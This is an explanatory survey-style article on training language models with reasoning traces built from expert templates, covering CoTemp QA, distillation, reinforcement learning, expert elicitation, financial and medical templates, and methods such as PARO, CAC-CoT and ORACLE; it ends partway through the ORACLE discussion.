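# Training language models on reasoning traces built from expert templates

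## What a templated reasoning trace is and how a model is trained on one

A large language model can write out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers a question, and developers can train it on examples of such traces. To make a templated trace, a developer fills the slots in a fixed outline, the template, with the facts of a real case. The template usually follows the way an expert or a known procedure handles every case of that kind, so a program or a second model can fill it thousands of times.

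Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, used a template short enough to show whole. Some of their questions come from CoTemp QA, a public set of questions about events that coincide in time. One question supplies ten facts about a man named Morus Hasratyan, nine of them jobs:

- Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust, 11 September 1972 to 18 December 1974
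- member of the Soviet Communist Party, 1955
- Haigazian University, 1965 to 1966
- Bishop's University, 1972 to 1975
- ISCTE – Lisbon University Institute, June 1957 to December 1960
- History Museum of Armenia, 1964 to 1975
- Royal Air Force College Cranwell, February 1959
- University of Detroit Mercy, September 1963
- Tagesspiegel, May to November 1957
- North Carolina State University, May 1962

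Where else did he work while Haigazian University employed him? The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, because 1965–1966 falls inside 1964–1975.

The template consists of two sentences, each ending in a slot. One begins "The temporal relation between the event in question and the event in context is", and its slot takes one of four labels: equal, overlap, during or mix. The other begins "I need to use the following facts to answer the question", and its slot takes the relevant fact, copied from the list. Here the slots hold "during" and the line about the museum. The answer follows and completes the example. Bhambri and colleagues describe this as splitting the problem into a classification step and a retrieval step.

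The trace never compares the two pairs of dates, which is the step most people would call the reasoning. The order is also slightly odd, because the label seems to depend on dates in the fact that follows it. Two other questions in the study both ask about "the same time interval", but one is labeled "during" and the other "mix".

A free-form trace has no steps or wording fixed in advance. The study includes one in the style of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for a question of the same type, which asks who else employed Stine Bosse while she worked at the telephone company TDC. The trace restates the question, picks out the TDC dates, and goes through nine other employers one at a time, marking each as before, after or overlapping. Her time at two of them, Tryg and Alka, covers the whole TDC period. After going back and forth over the singular word "employer"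 in the question, the trace gives both names. It is about 270 words long, compared with about 50 for the templated trace on the same question. A free-form trace for the Haigazian question would likewise go down the list, ruling out Bishop's University as too late and Detroit as too early, until only the museum was left.

### How the training works

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is text that sets out reasoning steps before or alongside the answer. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so each written step becomes input for later ones.

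Supervised fine-tuning means further training of an existing model to reproduce example outputs. Each example here has a question *q*, a trace *r* and an answer *a*. At each position in the trace and the answer, training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that comes next in the example, given the question and the tokens so far. Bhambri and colleagues did this with 3,798 CoTemp QA examples, in three passes, on a single graphics processor. At test time the model receives only the question and must write the trace and the answer itself.

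Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(q,r,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(r,a\mid q)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, 𝒟 is the training set and π is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. Training looks for the weights that make the trace and answer together as probable as possible given the question, on average over the examples. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this kind of training, writes the same objective as a loss to minimise and reports that the trace usually comes before the answer.

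With that arrangement the quantity inside the brackets splits in two:

$$\log \pi_{\theta}(r,a\mid q)=\log \pi_{\theta}(r\mid q)+\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid q,r)$$

The first term of the sum rewards the model for reproducing the trace, and the second rewards it for reproducing the answer given the trace. Neither term measures whether the steps are true or whether the model used them. In the Haigazian example, a model could copy the museum's name from the fact it has just quoted, or it could ignore its own trace and work out the answer from the ten original facts. Both methods would get the same score if they gave the right tokens the same probability.

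Bhambri and colleagues built a second training set in which every trace gives a wrong relation and a wrong fact but the answer is correct. They trained models on it with the same procedure, and these models still answered many questions correctly.

The formula leaves out two properties, trace validity and faithfulness. A trace is valid if every step is correct for the case at hand, whatever the final answer. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A valid trace can still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

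Most free-form traces get into training data through distillation, which is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. For their comparison, Bhambri and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on the training questions, kept the traces that ended in a correct answer, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The objective is the same as above, except that *r* is now a DeepSeek-R1 trace.

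In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the developer supplies questions and answers but no traces. The model writes its own attempts, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The reward is 1 if that answer matches the supplied one and 0 otherwise, usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 attempts at each question and scored each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely, including any bad steps that came before a good answer, because this reward doesn't check the steps either.

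Developers often run the two methods in sequence. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 10,000 traces written by people, then applied reinforcement learning to 100,000 questions that had answers but no traces.

### What a template can fix

Templates differ in how much they constrain a reasoning trace. A template may fix the order of the steps, the wording, or the choice of facts to mention. The CoTemp QA template fixes all three. The relation always comes before the fact, the sentences never vary, and a rule determines which fact to include.

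Pang and colleagues use looser templates. One of their tasks is to decide whether two numbers in a company's annual report refer to the same thing, such as its treasury shares at the end of the 2024 financial year. They give a large model an outline: analyse what each number means, then compare the two meanings by time, subject, scope and entity, and answer "no" if any of these differ. The outline fixes the order of the steps and what to compare. The large model fills in the details from the documents in its own words, with two hand-written examples to imitate.

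*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) uses an even looser template. It starts from finished free-form solutions to mathematical problems and cuts them wherever a cue such as "Wait" or "Hmm" suggests a new step. Each piece becomes a block of scratch work, and a larger model adds a short statement of what the block established. Every trace ends up with the same layout, but its solution method and facts stay the same as in the original. The instruction that Guo and colleagues gave their first reasoning model is close to the minimum. It told the model to reason and then answer, with each part between its own pair of tags. They kept the instruction simple on purpose, to avoid steering the content.

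A finding about a template that dictates every word may not apply to one that only sets the order of steps, even though papers on both call their data "structured".

### A short history

This part is history, and the models in it are far weaker than current ones.

*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model wrote out long addition line by line: 9 plus 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, carry 0. This is effectively a templated trace, with the digits as the slots. Nye and colleagues trained the models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits, then tested them on sums of nine and ten digits, which were out of distribution, meaning unlike the training cases in kind, length or difficulty. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one did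 better the larger they were. But somebody had to design the intermediate steps by hand for each new task, which the paper calls "sub-optimal". The paper then turned to executing computer programs, where the steps come from running the code.

Prompting offered a way to avoid the design work. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a handful of worked examples in front of the question instead of training the model. The best-known example is about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. With eight such examples, a model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights) set a record on school word problems. Smaller models gained nothing and often produced fluent but illogical steps. The researchers preferred prompting partly because collecting a large set of good traces for training is expensive.

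Later that year Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model produce its own training traces. The model attempted every question in a dataset, and the researchers kept the traces that led to right answers, fine-tuned it on them and repeated the cycle. Questions the model got wrong yielded no traces to train on, so the researchers gave it the correct answers and asked for traces leading to them. These are answer-aware traces, meaning traces written by a person or model that already has the answer. On a test of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5%, while a model thirty times its size trained to give answers directly scored 73.0%. Zelikman and colleagues also wrote that hand-made templates, already familiar by then, work only where someone already knows a general solution or can hard-code a reasonable rule of thumb.

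Large-scale distillation grew quickly in 2025. Guo and colleagues first showed that reinforcement learning alone could raise a model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. They then collected about 800,000 training examples, about 600,000 of which included reasoning, and used the resulting traces to train smaller models. Open projects followed, including *OpenThoughts* (2025), in which Guha, Marten and colleagues assembled 1.2 million examples from a teacher model and trained a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 53% on AIME 2025. The approach remains popular, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) calls it practical and competitive for smaller models.

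### Why people still write templates

Hand-written outlines are still used for reasoning traces, even though free-form traces are available by the million. *Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 111-billion-parameter reasoning model on 28,000 translation examples whose traces all follow what it calls a dynamic template.

The most obvious reason to use templated traces is that they cost less than human-written ones. Pang and colleagues had eight professional annotators write 10,000 traces and two financial experts check them. One outline and two examples replaced most of that labour, and the models trained on the resulting traces did about as well. Templated traces can also be very short, which reduces the compute needed to train and run a model. Those that the CoTemp QA models wrote averaged about 45 words, whereas the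 mathematical examples behind DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

Guo and colleagues found their model's output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", with English and Chinese mixed in one trace. They filtered out the worst examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. A template prevents these problems from the start, and people who rated the CoTemp QA traces found the templated ones much easier to follow. However, readability may not be a good reason to trust a trace, given what the training objective leaves out.

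Some developers mainly want control over the trace. They may require a set format, a given sequence of steps, or a check on particular assumptions, according to *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026). Asking a model for these is unreliable because public reasoning models follow instructions poorly, as *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* reports. Fixed slots also make traces easy to check. A program can compare the relation and the fact in a CoTemp QA trace with the right ones and return a yes or no, without a second model's noisy judgement. However, *Minimal Edits* warns that a model fine-tuned on whole traces can overfit to a narrow style or a single path to the solution when there are few examples.

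The case for templates is probably strongest in expert fields with few public examples. Pang and colleagues also worked on sorting bank transactions into 62 purposes, a task that rarely appears in models' training text. Their outline has the annotating model determine whether the account holder is a company or a person, then whether money came in or went out, and then match keywords and the other party to a category. One of its rules is to treat payments involving a court as penalties or compensation. A general-purpose teacher model may not apply such rules, or follow this order, unless someone writes them down.

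Guo and colleagues argue against this approach. They suspect that reasoning patterns defined by people keep a model from finding better ones, and they note that human solutions often omit the reflection and checking that help a model most. Their results give this some support. An intermediate version of their model, first trained on a few thousand traces in a readable, conversational style, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. The intermediate version did follow instructions far better. They attribute its lower score to the small size of the starting set, and later rounds of training more than made up the difference.

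But competition mathematics is what Pang and colleagues call an adaptive task, in which the solver must choose a method for each problem. Sorting bank transactions is a patterned task, in which one procedure handles every case and only the facts change. Lost exploration is much less of a concern there, because the outline already contains the method that a model would otherwise have to discover.

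## Choosing a suitable task and writing the template

A template only makes sense if the same steps solve every case. Pang and colleagues write this condition as

$$f(P, C_i) \rightarrow y_i$$

where *P* is the reasoning pattern, *C*ᵢ is the content of case *i* (its facts, its numbers and any knowledge it calls for), *f* is the act of applying the pattern to that content, and *y*ᵢ is the answer. In a patterned task *P* is fixed, and in an adaptive task it becomes *P*ᵢ because it can vary from case to case.

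Their examples of patterned tasks include sorting texts by topic under fixed definitions, checking claims against sources, extracting events from documents and simulating an algorithm by hand. Competitive programming and planning are adaptive tasks. Mathematics can be either, because an algebraic calculation follows a known routine but a varied set of problems requires choosing which routine to use.

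This definition doesn't limit how vague *P* can be. All of competition mathematics would count as patterned, because "Understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out, check the result" covers it. In practice, a task's suitability depends on how much of the reasoning *P* specifies and how much it leaves to *f*. A rough test is whether two competent people with the same case and the same template would fill each slot the same way.

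### Two procedures from finance

The two financial tasks that Pang and colleagues studied pass this test fairly well. Their full procedure for matching two numbers in company reports is:

1. Locate each number in its table or paragraph.
2. Interpret it there: the period, the company and the quantity it measures.
3. Align the names, so that "BHP Group Limited" and "the company" count as one entity, and "FY2024" and "as of June 2024" as one date.
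4. Compare the two descriptions and decide.

In their example, a share table in the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report lists 1,257,674 treasury shares, and a sentence elsewhere in the report gives the same number for "the group" at 30 June 2024. The numbers are easy to find, but most of the difficulty is in aligning them, because a reader has to know that BHP's financial year ends in June and that "the group" means the company in the table's heading. Their outline for the annotating model leaves the first and third steps implicit.

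In the bank-transaction task, 42 of the 62 purposes are corporate and 20 are personal. Each record gives the account holder, the direction of the payment, a free-text memo, the other party, and details such as the time and amount. The steps are:

1. Establish whether the holder is a company or a person, and whether money came in or went out.
2. Pick out the informative keywords, amounts, organisations and dates.
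3. Match these to the list of purposes, giving priority to authoritative signals such as a payment to a tax office, a court or a bank.
4. Choose the most plausible purpose.

Even this definite procedure is ambiguous in places. The instruction for the annotating model ranks memo keywords above the other party, which seems to differ from the priority in step 3. A payment to a court with the memo "consulting fee" could therefore be classified by either the memo or the recipient.

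One of their sample records shows a different gap. A technology company receives 10 million from another account in its own name, with the memo "Structured deposit principal". The holder is a company, the money came in, and the other party is neither a bank nor an authority, so no rule about the other party applies. The correct label is "Non-operating Income--Other Income", even though the money looks like the company's own deposit coming back, which most people wouldn't call income. To choose that label, an annotator needs to know a labelling convention that the four steps don't contain.

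### Medical diagnosis as a borderline case

Pang and colleagues also name medical diagnosis pipelines as a place where patterned tasks are common. Hsu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RGPO*, a method for training clinical reasoning that they earlier called RPRO, use a diagnostic template with four parts:

- **Case summary:** the key findings, in order.
- **Clinical significance:** what the pattern of symptoms indicates.
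- **Differential diagnosis:** the alternatives, with grounds for ruling each one out.
- **Most likely diagnosis:** a conclusion that the evidence supports.

General medical questions get a separate template, with steps for breaking the question down, gathering background knowledge, connecting it to the question and justifying an answer. A classifier assigns each case to a template.

The same diagnostic headings fit a patient with chest pain and a patient with a rash, but filling in "differential diagnosis" requires knowing what else could cause the findings and which possibilities are dangerous enough to exclude first. The diagnostic template has no rule for writing this list, so two good doctors could easily write different ones. The transaction template, by contrast, has explicit rules, such as the one about courts.

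They might not agree on the headings either. *MedCoT-RAG* (Wang, Khatibi and Rahmani, 2025) also models four steps on clinical practice, but its steps are clinical features, causal mechanism, differential diagnosis and synthesis of the evidence. The model has to explain how a disease process would produce the symptoms before it weighs the alternatives, a step that Hsu and colleagues don't include. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.1% on US medical licensing questions with this template, compared with 60.6% with a generic step-by-step prompt. However, Wang and colleagues also changed how the system retrieved documents, so the gain is only weak evidence about which headings are better.

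Diagnosis therefore follows a fixed set of headings, but the reasoning under at least one of them varies with the case. A template can ensure that a trace considers alternatives, but the model or person filling it in has to know which ones to consider.

### Getting the procedure out of an expert

Asking experts what they do is a natural but unreliable way to start. Some of the best measurements of what they leave out come from surgery. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening into the airway through the neck, and compared their teaching with a full list of steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions.

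The same researchers then used cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interview methods for drawing out how experts think. On average, the experts described 44% of the 46 steps without prompting and 66% with it. The study was small and covered only one procedure, but it suggests that a template from a single careful interview could still lack a third of the steps. The usual explanation is that years of practice make a skill automatic, so experts can no longer observe themselves doing it.

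Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, describe a way to reduce the losses. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the same operation. The questions covered its goal, the equipment, the major steps, the reasons for and against performing it, every decision with the conditions for each alternative, and the standard for success. Each surgeon corrected a write-up of their own interview. The researchers then merged the six write-ups into one document, which all six surgeons reviewed.

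Trainees who learned from this material scored 17.75 out of 19 on a practical checklist, while a control group scored 15.14. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the first group, which may account for some of the difference.

This kind of work can be slow. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviews that typically involve more than 15 experts and take three to six months. But *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* argues that linear, well-documented procedures, such as inserting a central venous catheter, may not need a traditional cognitive task analysis. The same probably applies to a bank with written classification rules.

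The alternative is to work from what experts do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in mathematics tutoring for young children. An earlier research team had interviewed four expert tutors and produced a three-step account of how they respond to a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 tutoring conversations with replies from novices and experts, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. They then had GPT-4o write new replies following each set of steps.

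Replies based on the steps from observed behaviour scored about 0.25 points higher on a 10-point scale than replies based on the steps from interviews. Requiring exactly three behavioural steps, to match the interview version, lowered quality by about 0.09 points. The researchers also gave the steps to people with no experience of tutoring mathematics. The gap between these novices and the experts was about half a point smaller with the behavioural steps than with the interview steps.

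These gains are small and mostly in tone. The behavioural list has separate steps for acknowledging the pupil's effort and for ending with encouragement, while the interview version includes encouragement only as one of ten options under a broader step. Replies became clearly more caring, but the improvement in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o also did the main scoring, and it rated its own guided replies above those of the human experts, so part of the advantage may reflect bias in how a language model scores replies. Still, the result fits the surgical evidence that experts regularly do things they don't list.

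In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) paired a fiction expert with a questioner who knew less about the field and kept asking why. Zou and Xu were themselves the expert and the questioner. Three language models gave 20 traces from these dialogues an average naturalness rating of 4.80, compared with 1.30 for 20 traces that the same expert wrote alone. The dialogue traces had no statistically significant lead in completeness, and the solo traces contained more information for their length. Natural wording matters little to a template writer, who will discard it, but the questioning may bring out steps that the expert would otherwise skip.

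One sensible approach might be to draft the template's steps from records of real decisions, then apply the draft to new cases, and then interview the experts about the cases where their answers differ from the template's.

### Step size, branches and exits

Evidence is mixed on how fine the steps should be, and most of it concerns free-form traces. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer learn better from shorter, simpler chains of reasoning. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites later work in which training on even a small amount of long-trace data made small students much worse.

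*Stepwise-Querying* (2026), however, found a benefit from asking the teacher to explain each step separately. Its method first gets a brief solution from the teacher, then makes a separate call for each step to request the intermediate calculations, the justification and any necessary conditions. In all 16 combinations of teacher, student and benchmark, students trained on these explanations did better than students trained on a single explanation of all the steps. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) found no consistent difference between detailed, minimal and summarised traces.

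Detail may help when it supplies a missing calculation and hurt when it consists of digressions and second thoughts, which would reconcile these findings. If so, a step should have its own slot when someone could check it separately or when its result affects later steps. The CoTemp QA template in the previous section breaks this rule because it has no slot for comparing the dates.

A template needs a branch wherever an expert's next step depends on the result of the last one. The surgeons omitted decisions more often than any other kind of step, so a first draft is likely to have fewer branches than the real practice. Interviewers can look for the missing branches directly. For *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy*, a study of kidney surgery, researchers brought a list of decisions that might come up during the operation and also asked surgeons about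 anomalies.

Some branches are short, such as the rules about the other party in a bank transaction. If the branches share almost nothing, separate templates are easier to write. Hsu and colleagues used one for diagnosis and another for general questions. However, a classifier may send a case to the wrong template, making every later step irrelevant to that case.

Templates also need a way to handle missing or contradictory evidence. The number-matching outline has none, since any difference means "no" and everything else means "yes". Suppose a paragraph mentions 1,257,674 treasury shares but gives no date. Nothing in it differs from the table, so a literal reading gives "yes", although the paragraph could be about another year. A third value, "cannot tell", would fix this if the instruction also defined when to use it. Contradictory evidence needs either a rule for which source to trust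 or the same "cannot tell" value.

Models can't be relied on to decline on their own when a question lacks essential information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions, and sometimes answered even after recognising that something was missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining, and that they often invented the missing context.

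A template's exit for cases it doesn't fit can be a plain instruction. The fine-tuning data in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt that warns of possible gaps in the task and instructs the model to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as it identifies one. A template can also have a category for whatever it doesn't cover. *Time-Action Analysis (TAA) of the Surgical Technique*, a study of hip replacement, uses a fixed list of surgical actions plus a class of "additional actions" for difficulties outside the list.

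Experts also tend to leave out exits, so it is worth asking about them. Trainees whom Campbell and colleagues taught from expert interviews rated their confidence in recognising when *not* to operate at 9.0 out of 10, compared with 5.1 in the control group, the widest gap on the 14-item questionnaire.

### Prompt, program or training

When a procedure is fixed, training a model on it may be unnecessary. The alternative that takes the least work is to put the procedure in the prompt. Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) did this in *FinCoT* for multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. They used an AI research tool to collect expert strategies for nine areas of finance, had people with financial training check them, and turned each one into a plain-text flowchart that a language model can read. This took about two hours of expert time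 per area. The prompt includes the flowcharts as a hint.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model without instruction training, accuracy rose from 63.2% with the bare question to 80.5% with flowcharts in the prompt. A prompt with tags for thinking and output but no flowcharts reached 78.5%, so most of the gain came from asking for organised reasoning. But the flowcharts made the output much shorter, about 380 tokens instead of 3,420.

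The full set of flowcharts gave the best result for only three of nine small models. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score in reasoning mode from 88.2% to 87.2%. It also lowered the score of Fin-o1-8B, which was already trained in financial reasoning, from 79.7% to 77.2%. Nitarach and colleagues suggest that an outside procedure can conflict with one the model has already learned.

They also tested each flowchart alone on questions from every area. On Qwen3-8B-Base, all nine scored between 78.9% and 80.7%, so using the portfolio management flowchart for every question worked as well as using the whole set. This makes it doubtful that the expert content contributed much to the scores.

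The other alternative is to turn the procedure into a program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, Mohsin and Aali, October 2026) compared this with fine-tuning on the same traces. A teacher model, Kimi-K3, worked through 553 practice tasks in customer service and tool use, and the researchers kept the 539 traces that reached the right result. They set aside a fifth of the tasks to choose between versions.

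To build the program, the researchers cut the traces into 3,141 segments and grouped similar ones. Claude 5 Opus turned the groups into 37 small operations, such as checking a request against company policy. Each operation is one call to an 8-billion-parameter model, Granite-4.2-8B, with an automatic check on its output and a fallback if the check fails. A search then started from a program the researchers had written by hand, added rules drawn from the traces, and kept the version that did best on the held-back tasks.

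The finished program runs alongside a student model whose weights never change. In phone troubleshooting (Telecom) and tool search, it writes the student's reasoning. In shop service (Retail), it checks the actions the student proposes. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that three Nemotron students solved.

| Test | Student | Untreated | Fine-tuned on traces | With program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
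| Telecom | Lightning | 47.4 | 47.4 | 94.4 |
| Telecom | Nano | 36.8 | 50.9 | 93.3 |
| Telecom | Super | 51.8 | 50.0 | 93.3 |
| Retail | Lightning | 75.4 | 72.8 | 82.5 |
| Retail | Nano | 64.0 | 76.3 | 83.3 |
| Retail | Super | 79.8 | 86.0 | 79.8 |
| Tool search | Lightning | 42.1 | 44.2 | 50.5 |
| Tool search | Nano | 45.3 | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Tool search | Super | 33.7 | 56.8 | 54.7 |

On Telecom the program beat fine-tuning by 42 to 47 points. Automatically optimising the student's prompt did little better than fine-tuning there, reaching 57.9% at most. The gap was much smaller on the other two tests, and fine-tuning won on both with the largest student. Nearly all these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

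The program had an advantage over fine-tuning because it made 100 to 117 extra model calls per task, and each task took 4.7 to 9.8 times as much computation as with the untreated student. But when Bhat and colleagues gave the same small model a similar amount of computation without the program, no student got above 55.3% on Telecom, so computation alone doesn't explain the gap.

Human and frontier-model knowledge explains more of the gain. The hand-written starting program alone raised Lightning's score on Telecom by 21 points, to 68.4%, and a frontier model's revisions, made without any traces, raised it to 75.4%. The rest of the rise, to 94.4%, came with the version built from traces. Fine-tuning this student on several hundred demonstrations produced no gain.

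This is only indirect evidence about templates, because Kimi-K3's traces were free-form. Bhat and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with and without the teacher's reasoning, and tested one fine-tuned version of each student.

Their results also offer a way to measure how patterned a task is. If a task is almost entirely procedure, it should hardly matter which model carries it out. Under the program, the gap between the best and worst Nemotron student shrank from 15.0 points to 1.1 on Telecom, but only from 11.6 to 9.4 in tool search. Bhat and colleagues treat this reduction as an upper estimate of how much of the difference between models is due to procedure, since the program also contains knowledge from the frontier models that helped build it.

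The prompt is the obvious first choice for a new task because it takes hours to write and minutes to change. A program is attractive when software can check each step's result, as it can with a customer record or a phone setting. Bhat and colleagues exclude tasks such as summarising, where quality is a matter of judgement.

Training is most justified when the steps come in a fixed order but each takes some reading, and when there are so many cases that a long prompt or a hundred extra calls per case would be too expensive. Matching numbers across annual reports is one such task. It takes reading because no simple check can confirm that "the group" in one paragraph is the company named above a table 60 pages away. Fine-tuning on templated traces followed by reinforcement learning worked well on this task.

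## Filling the template from real cases

The pair of BHP figures from Pang and colleagues, 1,257,674 treasury shares in a table and again in a paragraph, is small enough to work through by hand. The table has a column for each year and splits the closing number of shares into treasury shares and shares held by the public. With the four steps from the previous section as a template, a filled trace might read:

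1. **Locate.** Value 1 is in the share capital table, row "Treasury shares", column "2024". Value 2 is in the paragraph that begins "As at 30 June 2024".
2. **Interpret.** Value 1 is the number of treasury shares within BHP Group Limited's closing number of shares for 2024. Value 2 is the number of treasury shares the group had at 30 June 2024.
3. **Align.** "The group" is BHP Group Limited. The closing number for 2024 is the number at 30 June 2024, because the company's financial year ends on that day.
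4. **Decide.** The quantity, the company and the date all match. Answer: equivalent.

Replacing value 1 with the cell to its right, which shows 1,411,774 treasury shares for 2023, produces a near miss. The column in step 1 becomes "2023", the year in step 2 changes to match, and step 3 gives 30 June 2023. In step 4 the quantity and the company still match, but the dates are a year apart, so the answer is "not equivalent".

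This near miss is a bit too easy because the two figures differ, so a model could get the answer by comparing digits and never learn to read the column heading. The same table has a harder case, where the figure 2,112,071,796 appears in one column as the opening number of shares for 2022 and in another as the number of shares added that year when BHP unified its corporate structure. Because the digits are identical, only the interpretation in step 2 can give the right answer.

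### Rules, experts or a model

The easiest way to fill a template's slots is to copy in existing data. Every question in CoTemp QA comes with a relation label and a supporting fact, so Bhambri and colleagues could use a program to paste both into the two sentences of their template. They did the same for two other question sets. For MARCO, a collection of real queries to the Bing search engine, the slots hold one of five query types and the relevant passage. For bAbI, a set of simple reading exercises, they used 11 of the 20 exercise types.

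Filling slots by copying annotations takes almost no effort, and the copied slots are as accurate as the annotations. But a rule can only copy what someone has annotated, which is probably why the CoTemp QA template has no slot for comparing the dates. A program could compare them, but someone would have to write code that handles both "May, 1957" and "1964 to 1975".

Rules could fill part of the BHP trace. In 89% of Pang and colleagues' number pairs, both figures come from tables, and a program can read the row and column headings. But two columns of the BHP table are headed "2022 shares", so a rule that copied only that heading would give both columns the same label.

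Experts can handle such cases, but this takes much more work. Pang and colleagues' annotators wrote 10,000 traces by hand, and about 97% were right in the first round, which left roughly 300 for the expert checkers to find and correct. For the bank-transaction task, the team collected only 1,000 handwritten traces. Experts who write quickly also tend to write briefly, and a study of fertility treatment discussed below suggests that short traces are poor examples to imitate.

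The third option is to have a strong language model fill the template. Pang and colleagues call their version PARO, short for "Pattern-Aware LLMs as Rationale Annotators". Its prompt has four parts:

- The ordinary task instruction, such as deciding whether two numbers are equivalent and answering "yes" or "no".
- The expert steps in words, with a request to write the reasoning between a pair of tags.
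- Two complete traces that a person wrote by hand, as examples of the format.
- The new case, without its answer.

Pang and colleagues ran this prompt on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and used 1,000 of the resulting traces for each task. The model also produces long free-form reasoning before its reply, but PARO uses only the reasoning between the tags.

Pang and colleagues withheld the answer so that the model couldn't skip the reasoning and go straight to a known conclusion. Withholding it also lets a developer check the traces, since one that ends in the wrong answer probably contains an error. Pang and colleagues don't describe filtering traces this way. Without such a filter, some training examples might argue for "no" and then give "yes" as the answer.

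### Looser and stricter variants

PARO fixes the steps and leaves the wording to the model. In *CAC-CoT*, Choi, Kwon and Lee (2025) did roughly the opposite, leaving the steps open but giving the model two lists of 20 fixed phrases to connect them. Confidence connectors, such as "Yes, that checks out", mark the reasoning so far as correct. Reflection connectors, such as "That step could be flawed", introduce a recheck.

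Their prompt also has rules about when to use the phrases and when to stop. The model has to start with a deliberately wrong attempt, pause after every step, and never use two connectors in a row. If the trace passes 10,000 characters or repeats the same check more than three times, it has to end with a fixed sentence admitting failure. The model also has to fail on purpose occasionally, to simulate problems that stay unsolved.

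Choi and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, an inexpensive general-purpose model that is now well out of date, to write traces for questions from s1 and LIMO, two public collections of hard problems. The final 1,391 traces averaged about 1,840 tokens, compared with 9,290 for s1's own free-form traces, and had about half as many connectors per thousand tokens.

They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on this data. Its score on a test of easy questions in English rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. On five harder benchmarks, its average rose only from 50.1% to 50.4%, while three models trained on long free-form traces averaged between 54.6% and 57.6%. The method therefore seems to teach brevity on easy questions more than problem solving.

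The connectors may still help on hard questions. When Choi and colleagues kept the length rules but dropped the connectors, the average on the hard benchmarks fell to 45.4%, although the score on easy questions rose. A different list of connectors gave 48.0%, so the exact phrases probably don't matter much.

A fixed phrase can also have no effect on the reasoning around it. In one of their sample traces, "Hmm, that might be a dead end" interrupts a long calculation, but the next line is the same formula, slightly rearranged, and the calculation continues from there.

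*ORACLE* (Yang, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses a stricter template, with slots in every step for the question to settle, the facts, the rule to apply, a review of the facts and rule, the outcome of that review, and the result. The facts and rule follow the form of a syllogism so that a symbolic reasoning engine, a program that derives conclusions from formal statements, can try to carry out the step.

In the first stage, Yang and colleagues prompted a small model with two handwritten examples, kept the traces that followed the template and reached the right answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. In the second, the fine-tuned model generated several versions of each step. A language model translated each version into formal logic, and the engine ran it. If the run succeeded, the engine's conclusion went into the result slot.

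Each version also gets a score. A step earns 3 points if it runs, 2 if it doesn't run but a language model judges it correct, and 0 otherwise. Whether or not it runs, it earns another 5 if the language model judges it feasible. At each level, the search continues from the three best of nine versions, and only complete traces with the right final answer go into the training set. Yang and colleagues also paired steps that ran with alternatives that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the ones that ran.

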